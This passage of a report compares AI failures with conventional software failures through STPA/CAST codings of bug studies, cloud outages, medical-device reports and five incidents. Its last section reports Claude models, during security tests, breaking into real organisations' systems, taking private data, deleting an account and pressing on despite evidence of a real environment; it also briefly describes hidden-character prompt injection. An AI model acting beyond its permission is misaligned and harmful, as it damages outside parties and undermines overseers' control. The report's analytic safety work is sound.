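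Counting is also uneven between the two kinds of system. A car crash usually gets its own entry, but a single entry can cover harm to thousands of people by a decision system. Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the database, describe how hard it is to decide whether the Dutch benefits scandal is one incident or a separate incident for each family. The database treats it as one. Crashes sometimes share an entry too, as with the American regulators' investigation of more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Autopilot.

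The 12 chatbot entries that Mengesha and colleagues found for 2025 are just as uneven. Six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three combined many cases into one story. They estimated that the 12 entries together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Comparing numbers of entries can therefore make physical systems look responsible for a larger share of harm than they are.

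News coverage also introduces distortions. Mengesha and colleagues expect it to favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and widespread harm. Hoffmann also suspects it under-represents integration harm. Gao and colleagues think the low figures for data problems partly reflect what users can see. A user will notice an offensive answer but may never learn that a company stored its training data carelessly.

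The most serious weakness for the comparison with other software is that journalists can rarely establish why the software acted as it did, which is where the theoretical arguments predict a difference. They can usually establish that someone died or lost money, and often what state the system was in, such as a car in the wrong lane. Paeth and colleagues write that editors often lack basic facts about the system involved. Even its developer may not have kept the logs. Another taxonomy in the database deals with the uncertainty about causes by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential", and by 2024 its annotators had applied it to 188 incidents.

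Speakers at a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 discussed how to get better records. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) separated accidents from attacks on AI systems and from deliberate misuse. (The number in the title counts individual reports, and one incident often has several.) Sean McGregor, who founded the database, argued that data on accidents are politically difficult to collect because they also bear on product liability. Companies have less reason to hide attacks and already work together on security.

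In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Violet Turri of the SEI (2026) gave three reasons why outsiders struggle to explain an AI incident: the system's behaviour depends closely on its data and setting, something can go wrong at many points in its life, including retraining, and what outsiders can observe may not reveal the cause. She proposed a compulsory federal system for collecting first-hand reports that investigators could check, with an anonymous channel for engineers. She also suggested registering AI systems before anything goes wrong, so that investigators could trace their history. US medical device manufacturers already have to report deaths and serious injuries, whether or not the device contains AI.

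## Studies that compare AI with other software

The incident reviews contain few failures of ordinary software, so they cannot show whether AI fails differently. Researchers have compared the two in a few areas where records of both already exist, such as software bugs, cloud outages and faulty medical devices. Hardly any of this work sorts failures by loss, hazard, unsafe control action and loss scenario. Some of its measurements, such as repair time, concern what happens after an accident and fit none of these four levels.

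### Bugs in the same projects

Comparing bugs within one software project removes many other differences, because the same team and tools produce both the machine-learning code and the rest. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, made this comparison for 40 open-source systems, including a simulator for drones and cars and a program that turns speech into text. All used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The researchers sorted by hand a sample of 386 bug reports and accepted fixes. Of these, 158 were users' questions, problems that nobody could reproduce, or other items that were not bugs. Of the remaining 228, 109 affected a machine-learning component and 119 affected only the rest of the software.

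Morovati and colleagues conclude that machine-learning components are more error-prone than other components, on the grounds that they take about a tenth of development time but account for 48 per cent of the real bugs. The figure of a tenth comes from earlier research, not from the projects they studied. The 48 per cent is an average across projects using three neural-network toolkits, and the share varied widely, from 72 per cent with PyTorch to 31 per cent with TensorFlow and 15 per cent with Keras. A sample with fewer reports from PyTorch projects would have produced a much lower average.

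Their comparison of repairs rests on firmer ground:

| Measure | Machine-learning bugs compared with other bugs |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per fix | More, with a medium effect |
| People who worked on the fix | More, with a small effect |
| Lines of code changed | More, with a small effect |
| Files changed | No significant difference |
| Time from report to closure | No significant difference |
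| Experience of the developers | No significant difference |
| Bugs reopened later | 5.5% against 4.2%, not significant |
| Fixes accepted without a review | 13.7% against 37.8% |

Machine-learning bugs differ most clearly from other bugs in the number of commits their fixes took. For a randomly chosen bug of each kind, the chance that the machine-learning bug took more commits is about 34 percentage points higher than the chance that it took fewer. This may partly reflect caution, since developers reviewed fixes to machine-learning code far more often, and a reviewer who asks for changes usually causes another commit. The time from report to closure is a crude measure of effort because it includes any weeks when nobody worked on the bug.

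Morovati and colleagues looked for causes only among the machine-learning bugs, so they could not compare them with the causes of other bugs. They began with nine categories designed for deep-learning software, but 72.5 per cent of the bugs fitted none of them. They then sorted the leftover bugs with a second list, and the largest groups were logic errors (36.7 per cent) and configuration errors (19 per cent). Both are long-familiar kinds of software error, although a logic error here could be a wrong calculation of the gradients that guide a network's training. When the team used software to group the fixes by topic, the most common topic was the other software packages that a project depends on.

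All of these bugs are mistakes in the code that builds, trains or runs a model. The theoretical case that AI failures differ from other software failures is strongest where the code is correct but the trained model still makes errors. Such errors might never appear in a project's list of fixed bugs. The study therefore covers only programming mistakes, which are one part of the loss-scenario level.

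### Outages in Microsoft's cloud

Running software also fails for reasons other than bugs. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. The researchers collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from Microsoft's generative AI services, such as the one that gives customers access to OpenAI's GPT models, and an equal number from its other cloud services. The paper gives repair times in arbitrary units because Microsoft does not allow publication of the actual times.

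| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---:|---:|
| Incidents that people detected before any automatic monitor | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to restore the service (arbitrary units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Incidents that engineers ended with an improvised fix | 22.4% | 54.7% |

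In STPA, a monitor is a feedback channel, so the first three rows show a real difference at the level of loss scenarios. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the generative AI services being new. Almost 46 per cent of these services were still in development or preview, and many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other services. The table therefore compares new software with old software as well as AI with other software. Comparing only finished services would help to separate the two effects.

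The difference may persist partly because monitors typically count errors and delays, while a language model can return nonsense promptly and without an error message, so users often have to report it. Invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5 per cent of the serious generative AI incidents. In the rest, the service slowed down or became unavailable (49.8 per cent), or a model or its resources failed to deploy (35.7 per cent). Ordinary monitors should be able to detect most of these other incidents.

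Chen and colleagues also found that generative AI services took 72 per cent longer to restore on average, and that they took longer whatever the severity of the incident or the type of remedy. Morovati and colleagues found no difference in the time to fix a bug, but the two findings could easily both be true, because restoring a service is a different job from correcting its code. Of the serious generative AI incidents, code bugs caused 21.5 per cent, but engineers ended only 7.6 per cent by changing code. More often they went back to an earlier version, changed a setting, improvised or found that the service had recovered without help.

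The researchers coded causes in detail only for the generative AI incidents:

- *Infrastructure, such as hardware, networks and storage:* 27.2 per cent
- *Configuration:* 24.5 per cent
- *Code bugs:* 21.5 per cent
- *Incorrect use by customers:* 14.1 per cent
- *Mistakes by operators:* 12.7 per cent

These shares add up to 100 per cent, and none of the categories is an error that a model learned in training. Two coders derived the categories from the incidents themselves, so a common cause would probably have earned a place. The selection of incidents may explain its absence, however. A wrong answer to one customer does not count as a severe incident. The sample also included only incidents with a detailed account of the cause, and an engineer can write one about an expired password much more easily than about a model's odd reply. (The coders' reported agreement is very high, but they repeated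 the labelling several times and kept the best round.)

Even a model's bad output can have an ordinary hardware cause. In some incidents, faulty graphics processors made a model produce gibberish, though someone who saw only the text would probably have blamed the model.

### Medical devices

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from health care, where researchers have applied much the same coding scheme to ordinary software and to AI. The reports that American manufacturers must send to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) go into a public database called MAUDE. In *Using FDA reports to inform a classification for health information technology safety*, Magrabi, Ong and Runciman (2012) reviewed nearly 900,000 of these reports, found 678 about health information technology, and used them to expand an existing 32-category classification.

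Coders later applied the scheme to reports about devices that use machine learning, which directly tested whether categories from ordinary software fit AI. They had to add three categories. One covers using a device for something it is not meant to do, another covers mistakes people make while operating it, and the third covers errors in how an algorithm turns its input into a result. Only the third has much to do with machine learning, and conventional programs can make such errors too.

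The table compares those reports with the problems that a safety team recorded in the English health service's national computer programme. The same research group analysed both sets.

| | Devices with machine learning, United States, 2015–2021 | Health service computer systems, England, 2005–2011 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Events | 266 | 850 |
| Could have caused harm in other circumstances | 66% | 68% |
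| Near miss | 4% | 4% |
| Disrupted care without harming anyone | 9% | 24% |
| Harmed a patient | 16% | 3% |
| Mainly technical problems | 93% of events | 92% of contributing problems |
| How much likelier human errors were to cause harm | About 4 times | About 4 times |

The two sets had similar shares of dangerous circumstances and a similar mix of technical and human problems. In both, human problems were rare but much more likely than technical ones to hurt someone, although the estimate for machine learning is based on only 18 events.

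The large gap in harm has explanations other than AI. The American rules select for deaths, injuries and dangerous malfunctions, while the English team logged every safety event it handled. Many of the American devices were also physical machines, while the English systems mostly handled records. In 23 of the 43 harmful American events, a patient received additional X-rays, usually because a scan had to be repeated, and in three others a moving part of a mammography machine struck someone. This again suggests that losses depend more on whether a system has physical parts than on whether it uses AI.

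None of the losses looks new. Besides the additional radiation, they included misplaced surgical screws, low blood sugar and an unplanned pregnancy. It is harder to tell how often the algorithms were to blame, because a single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 American reports, and its faults were mostly mechanical or electrical. In 82 per cent of all the reports, the problem arose while the device was acquiring data, which suggests that the algorithms were seldom to blame. Algorithm errors were the main cause in 25 reports, or 9 per cent. If none of those 25 involved the mammography machine, they make up 30 per cent of the reports about the other devices.

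Five reports described people who used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and were shown the result "normal sinus rhythm". The monitor was designed to detect irregular rhythms and could not detect heart attacks. At least one person put off going to hospital because of the result. In STPA terms, the hazard was that someone having a heart attack believed their heart was fine. The device met its specification, but the users' process model did not match what it could detect. A monitor with hand-written rules that displayed the same message could also have misled them.

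The number of reports about a device is a poor guide to its risk. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood glucose monitor with 275 reports. The database labelled 231 of them as malfunctions, but many were users' mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for just 36 devices, about 5 per cent of those it examined. The lack of reported events for the other devices does not show that they had no problems.

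Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. Of these recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices that reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, which does not require new trials on people. That larger group includes devices without software, so the higher rate may be due to software in general rather than AI. Other software-related devices would be a fairer comparison, and *Regulatory insights from 27 years of artificial intelligence* treats their recalls as a separate group.

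Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. They suggest that investors may pressure these companies to launch products quickly. If so, some of the early recalls have an organisational cause that could affect any product.

Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls (60 per cent) to diagnostic or measurement errors, whereas algorithm errors were the main cause in only 9 per cent of the reports. These figures appear to conflict over how often algorithms are at fault, partly because the categories describe different things. "Diagnostic error" describes what the device did, which is close to an unsafe control action, while "algorithm error" describes a reason for it. A wrong measurement caused by a worn sensor, for example, counts as a diagnostic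 error but not as an algorithm error. The unit of counting also differs, since one unreliable machine can generate a report every time it breaks down but only a few recalls.

### Security flaws

People who study software security disagree about whether AI needs its own procedures. Over three decades they have developed a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a weakness that an attacker could exploit privately tells the company that makes the software, the company repairs it, and the details become public afterwards. If several companies are affected, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), can help them act together.

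*Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, recommends applying existing policies for disclosing and managing software vulnerabilities to AI. It lists attacks particular to machine learning, such as corrupting the training data or disguising an input so that a model misreads it, alongside attacks through traditional software flaws. It treats the existing policies as suitable for both.

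Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, want a specialised process instead. They use the word "flaws" to include algorithmic problems that are not security holes. *FLARE-AI* (2026) takes a similar position. It says that the existing system has accepted some machine-learning vulnerabilities but has no precedent for many other cases. It adds that coordination is particularly difficult when one flaw affects several AI systems.

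The two sides differ less in practice than in their arguments, because people who think the existing reporting system does not fit AI have kept much of its procedure and widened the range of things one can report. FLARE-AI is also a website where anyone can fill in a form about an AI flaw, vulnerability or incident. The site turns the form into a standardised report and can send it to the SEI, government agencies, incident databases or the developer. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes this process as mirroring older reporting systems, including the CERT Coordination Center's platform.

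Companies have not yet settled which problems they will accept as reportable. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 64 per cent had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities and 18 per cent explicitly mentioned vulnerabilities in AI. Where policies took a position, they most consistently accepted vulnerabilities in AI systems (91 per cent) and most often excluded problems with AI features (50 per cent). The survey had no comparison group of ordinary software companies, so it is unclear whether 64 per cent is low for the industry.

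Much of this disagreement also arises because some people look at the causes of failures and others look at what the system does. Poisoned training data and vulnerabilities in the surrounding software are causes, so they belong in loss scenarios. Disclosure works well for them because a vendor can find the cause and remove it. A report that a chatbot can be talked into writing a fraudulent letter describes the system's behavior, and there may be no separate cause to remove, since the product is meant to write convincing letters. The same survey found that vendors' policies concentrate on technical weaknesses, while the AI incidents that occur mostly involve harmful content. Someone who counts weaknesses will therefore see more similarity to other software than someone who counts harmful outputs.

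Conventional code can fix some weaknesses that are specific to AI. Chen and colleagues describe characters that are invisible on a screen but that a language model can read. An attacker could use them to hide text in a request and change the model's answer without the user noticing. Microsoft's engineers added a few lines of code that delete these characters before the request reaches the model. Bias in a model would be much harder to fix this way.

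### Neumann's classes of computer risk

Lists of what goes wrong with computers are much older than today's AI. In his 1994 book *Computer-Related Risks*, Peter Neumann set out ten sources of trouble, from mistakes in the requirements to acts of God. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, considered using his list for AI but found it too broad in some respects and too narrow in others. They proposed four questions to ask about each failure:

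- What were the consequences, and did they fall on individuals, companies or communities?
- Was it accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious?
- How hard would it have been to prevent?
- At which stage of the product's life did the problem enter?

The scheme's question about consequences concerns losses, and its questions about intention and stage concern loss scenarios. No part of the scheme corresponds to a hazard or an unsafe control action. None of the questions is specific to AI, and Scott and Yampolskiy apply them to several failures that did not involve AI. These include the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and a digital currency exchange that lost $137 million when the only person who knew the master password died. They included such cases because they expect AI to fail in some of the same ways. The scheme therefore assumes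 that AI failures have much in common with other failures, so it cannot be evidence that they do.

Scott and Yampolskiy left out hardware, which they considered increasingly irrelevant. But infrastructure was the largest single cause of serious generative AI incidents at Microsoft, and Neumann's list covers it. There are examples of all ten of his classes from systems that use AI or from the hardware they run on. Most of the examples below come from Chen and colleagues or from Scott and Yampolskiy.

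| Neumann's source of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirements | A scheduling program followed hourly demand in Starbucks cafés and gave staff erratic shifts |
| System design | One customer's requests could use so many resources that a whole AI service became overloaded |
| Hardware design | A flaw in Intel processors weakened memory protection for any program that ran on them |
| Software implementation | An upload tool accepted badly formatted training data, and the training then failed |
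| Mistakes in use and operation | Engineers set up too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Wilful misuse | People collected loyalty points from Domino's by showing its app fake pictures of pizza |
| Equipment malfunction | Faulty graphics processors made a model produce gibberish |
| Environment | Covid-19 looked so much like sepsis to a hospital model that its alerts more than doubled |
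| Faulty analysis | A model for predicting sepsis did much worse in hospitals than its maker had claimed |
| Maintenance and upgrades | An update removed a setting that another component still used |

A full table shows that the old causes still operate in AI systems, as the studies of bugs, outages and devices also found, but it does not show that the list of causes is complete. Scott and Yampolskiy mention a neural network that reported sheep in pictures without any. The nearest class is "software implementation", but that class refers to program bugs, and a learned error like this can occur without one.

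Nobody has measured how often errors of this type cause harm compared with the other ten sources. The closest available count is the 25 algorithm errors among the FDA's reports, but it combines errors learned from data with errors in hand-written code. In one report, a device that estimates blood flow from heart scans found no serious problem in a patient who had just had a heart attack. A second analysis gave much worse figures, and the patient needed an emergency procedure. Devices of this kind can use a neural network to trace the arteries and a conventional physics model to calculate the flow, and it is unclear from the report which was wrong.

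## Five incidents analysed in the same terms

Device reports and incident databases rarely contain enough detail to explain why a system acted as it did. A few accidents have a much fuller record, because courts, regulators or the companies involved investigated them closely. Four of them form a grid:

| | AI | Other software |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco | The Boeing 737 MAX's automatic nose-down function |
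| Non-physical | An algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost | Horizon, the accounting system of the UK Post Office |

The fifth case is a group of intrusions by AI agents during security tests, which came to light in 2026. These agents are non-physical too, but they choose their own actions from a very wide range, whereas the ranking algorithm could only enrol patients or refer them to a doctor.

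The SEI has published a coding of the ranking algorithm. The codings of the other four cases are original to this report. They apply the definitions in the *STPA Handbook* to the published facts, and another analyst might well draw the system boundaries differently.

### An algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost

Walsh and Schulker chose incident 124 in the AI Incident Database for a full CAST analysis. In this case, a health system used a machine-learning model to allocate places in a "high-risk care management" programme. American health systems run these programmes to give extra attention to patients with complex needs, but places are limited because the programmes are expensive. The developers used future cost as the measure of need and trained the model to predict it from past insurance claims. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile joined automatically, and those between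 the 55th and 97th went to a doctor for evaluation. Kroll and colleagues also describe the model.

The measurements come from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, so the model gave them lower scores. Without this disparity, the Black share of patients above the threshold would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

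| Layer | Coding |
|---|---|
| Loss | Death or injury of a patient |
| Hazard | A patient with complex needs is without the programme's extra care |
| Violated constraint | The system must enrol high-risk patients in the programme |
| Unsafe control action | The algorithm does not enrol a patient when the patient has complex needs (not provided) |
| Loss scenario | The algorithm predicted future claims, which understate the needs of people who use less health care |

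These entries follow Walsh and Schulker, except that the table rewords the hazard as a state. Their loss is an inference, since they identify no patient in their slides who died or became sicker for lack of a place. The constraint also cannot be fully met when high-risk patients outnumber places. The algorithm wrongly gave places to healthier people ahead of sicker ones, and did so along racial lines. This is the kind of harmful pattern Koopman and Widen describe, and "death or injury" alone does not express it.

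The next step in the analysis is the control structure. Engineers train the algorithm, and administrators approve or reject its use. The algorithm enrols patients or refers them to doctors, who can also enrol them. For each of these four controllers, Walsh and Schulker then ask what it was responsible for, how it contributed to the loss, and why:

- *The engineers* had to create a model that would distribute medical resources effectively, but they chose an imperfect stand-in for need. They knew little about the medical and social context, had no better measure available, and got no feedback about the model's effectiveness in use.
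- *The administrators* were responsible for the distribution itself and approved the model. They could not see how it worked, and they lacked the same feedback.
- *The algorithm* failed to enrol patients with complex needs, because it was predicting claims.
- *The doctors* also failed to enrol such patients. The model made some assignments automatically, and the doctors trusted it and showed a similar bias in their own decisions.

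One of the engineers' reasons is doubtful, because a better measure may have been available. Walsh and Schulker themselves recommend that the model predict something like the number of active chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues tested a similar change with the algorithm's manufacturer. When the model predicted a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients with the same score fell by 84 per cent.

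In the fourth step, the analyst looks for flaws in the structure as a whole. Walsh and Schulker find that the algorithm had a lot of authority over decisions, and that administrators and doctors didn't know how it scored patients, although they had knowledge that could have improved its design. The most important flaw was probably the lack of feedback, because nobody was checking who got the places. They suggest measuring the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients, which would have exposed the problem only if someone had compared the results by race.

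The analysis ends with four recommendations:

1. Include subject experts and diverse panels in the design and review of the algorithm.
2. Train the model to predict something other than insurance claims.
3. Collect and publish anonymised results of the algorithm's decisions.
4. Try other divisions of work between people and the model, such as a model that advises doctors or audits their decisions.

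On the fourth recommendation, Walsh and Schulker warn that a human in the loop does not eliminate risk, because people may trust an algorithm too much or share its biases. A model that only advised doctors would therefore help only if the doctors did not have the same bias. Obermeyer and colleagues' findings give this some support, since doctors corrected a small part of the disparity but far less than a better-chosen prediction would have.

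### A robotaxi that moved with a person underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco crossing and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled forward with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

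| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---:|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing. The robotaxi predicts that she will be clear of its lane in time and keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
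| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the vehicle |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

This incident involved two accidents, and people disagree about whether the first was avoidable. Cruise said that the robotaxi "unavoidably struck her". Koopman points out that, by Exponent's figures, it could have avoided her completely if it had begun to brake when she entered its lane. Any real system needs time to react, so Cruise's statement is defensible for the last second before the collision, but it is less convincing for the last eight. The car had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, though California law requires drivers to slow down for someone on a crossing.

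The second accident is easier to code, because the robotaxi had already stopped.

| Layer | Coding |
|---|---|
| Loss | Severe injury of a pedestrian |
| Hazard | The vehicle is moving while a person is underneath it |
| Violated constraint | The vehicle must stay still whenever a person may be underneath it |
| Unsafe control action | The software commands a pull-over when a person is under the vehicle (provided) |
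| Loss scenario | The software had lost track of the pedestrian and classified the collision as a side impact, after which its rules called for a pull-over |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the unsafe command in almost these terms. The software was supposed to pull over after some collisions and stay put after others, depending partly on where the impact had been. In this case it pulled over when it should have stayed put. A mistake in its map contributed, because it led the software to miss that the car was already in the outermost lane. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them as belonging to a trapped person. The car stopped after 20 feet only because her body made a wheel slip and the software detected a fault in the vehicle's motion. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

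The loss scenario therefore combines learned and ordinary software. A machine-learning model made the early prediction that the pedestrian would be out of the way. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) adds that the training data apparently contained no examples of legs sticking out from under a car. But a person decided that a car should move by itself after a side impact, and a programmer could have written the same rule for a car with no learned parts. This accident, too, involved no hardware or software failure, according to Exponent.

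Koopman thinks the rule may have been a response to complaints that stranded robotaxis were blocking streets and fire engines. If so, Cruise put one safety constraint, keeping lanes clear, ahead of another, staying still after a crash. The car requested guidance from remote staff but didn't wait for a reply. Nobody was behind the wheel, and Koopman argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging.

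Cruise's conduct after the injury deprived regulators of feedback they needed, though it could not have caused the injury. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. At the meetings, Cruise's representatives played, or tried to play, the full video but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company later agreed to pay $500,000 over a false report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

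Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and stated that, with the update, the car would have stayed still. It estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Nobody could check these claims on the road for long, because Cruise had shut down by the time NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the investigation.

### The nose-down function of the Boeing 737 MAX

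The 737 MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tend to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Engineers wrote all of its rules by hand, without any machine learning.

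A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines aircraft of the same type crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The official accident reports, from Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) and Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2022), describe a similar sequence. On each flight, one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors read far too high. MCAS used only that sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Lion Air pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

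| Layer | Coding |
|---|---|
| Loss | Death of everyone on board and destruction of the aircraft |
| Hazard | The aircraft is descending too steeply for its height |
| Violated constraint | The aircraft must not descend more steeply than its height allows |
| Unsafe control action | MCAS commands nose-down when the angle of attack is normal (provided) |
| Loss scenario | MCAS relied on one sensor, which was wrong, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly correct any unwanted command |

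Unlike the Cruise case, this one involves a faulty part. The Lion Air sensor was off by about 21 degrees because of a mistake in an earlier repair. Investigators disagree about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. The Ethiopian bureau blamed an electrical fault, while the US National Transportation Safety Board thought something, most likely a bird, had hit it. The dispute doesn't change how the incident is coded, because MCAS would have acted on the false reading in either case.

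The Indonesian investigators traced the reliance on one sensor to Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted command within seconds. On that assumption, a false reading was not especially dangerous, and a single sensor met the certification requirements. But the flight manuals did not describe MCAS, and the warning for disagreement between the two sensors was not working on the Lion Air aircraft. The pilots therefore had to diagnose a function they may never have heard of while several other alarms were going off.

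Feedback was missing on the ground as well. The Lion Air aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight, when the crew saved it by switching off the electric trim. Their log entry left out the most important symptoms, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned of them. The Ethiopian pilots did know about MCAS and also switched off the electric trim, but they were flying too fast to move the stabiliser back by hand.

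Boeing later changed the software so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot overpower the pilots.

### The Post Office's Horizon accounts

The UK Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who run most branches as independent businesses, had to use it for their accounts and pay any shortfall it showed. Some of the shortfalls did not exist. In one branch, Horizon recorded a single £8,000 cash transfer four times, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. The High Court examined this bug and many others in a 2019 judgment.

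The Post Office pursued sub-postmasters for such sums for years. The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, put the number of people convicted at about 1,000. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes people who were liable for small sums and others who went to prison. Victims also lost their jobs or became seriously ill, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (2025). Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result and at least 59 more contemplated suicide. These deaths are harder to attribute than those in an air crash, and the suicide figure does not firmly establish the cause in every case.

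| Layer | Coding |
|---|---|
| Loss | Imprisonment, loss of income, ill health and death |
| Hazard | A sub-postmaster is liable for money that was never missing |
| Violated constraint | Sub-postmasters must be liable only for money that is really missing |
| Unsafe control action | The Post Office demands repayment or prosecutes when the shortfall exists only in Horizon's records (provided) |
| Loss scenario | The Post Office took Horizon's figures as proof, although some of its senior staff knew that the system had bugs |

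In this case the unsafe control action came from an organisation. Horizon only reported a figure, and people decided what to do about it. An analyst who drew the system boundary around the software alone would find the wrong figure in an account but miss the prosecutions.

In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Williams blames the suffering on "misplaced reliance upon the dependability and accuracy of Horizon". This reliance was often less innocent than that of the doctors who trusted their algorithm. According to Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025), Williams found that a number of senior people at the Post Office had known of bugs in the original version of Horizon but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He concluded that others should at least have known that the system could make errors. The courts were a weak safeguard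 because English law presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was contrary evidence, which a sub-postmaster had little chance of producing.

The harm has also outlasted the software errors. The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025) quotes Williams's finding that a significant percentage of the postmasters who died during the inquiry had not received the full compensation they were due.

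### Intrusions by Claude during security tests

Anthropic, an American AI company, tests the hacking ability of its Claude models before it releases them. In a typical exercise, a model has to break into the computers of a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) analyses four incidents in which models entered the systems of real organisations instead. The incidents involved seven test runs and four models. Some models obtained private data, and one also deleted a user's account.

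Anthropic's instructions wrongly stated that there was no internet access, and they set no limits on which systems a model could search. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error about access to a misunderstanding between the company and the outside firm that had built the tests. Neither firm noticed the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then had not detected the intrusions.

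| Layer | Coding |
|---|---|
| Loss | Outside organisations lose data or lose control of private information |
| Hazard | A party without permission has access to an organisation's computer system |
| Violated constraint | Only parties with the owner's permission may have access to a system |
| Unsafe control action | The model acts on an outside system when the owner has not given permission (provided) |
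| Loss scenario | The test boundary was open, the instructions were false and incomplete, and the model misread or disregarded evidence about its surroundings |

The people running the tests took unsafe control actions too. They started the exercises while the test machines were connected to the internet. In one incident the model accidentally broke its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed because of another configuration error. The model tried seven more times to give up, then gained access to another organisation's system.

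All four incidents involve the same unsafe control action by the model, but the process model behind it varied:

- *Claude Mythos 5* described its surroundings as simulated in most of its written reasoning. The evidence did not justify this. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies classed 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so at only 1 per cent of its steps.
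- *An internal research model* tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped.
- *Claude Opus 4.7* recognised that its target was a real company. Its error concerned permission, because it treated the company as part of the exercise.
- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* also treated the outside systems as part of the exercise, and never questioned whether it had permission.

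Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had acted on a false belief. By September it thought that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. A CAST analyst would count both the open boundary and the models' behaviour as causes. Models can also take unauthorised actions without a boundary error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

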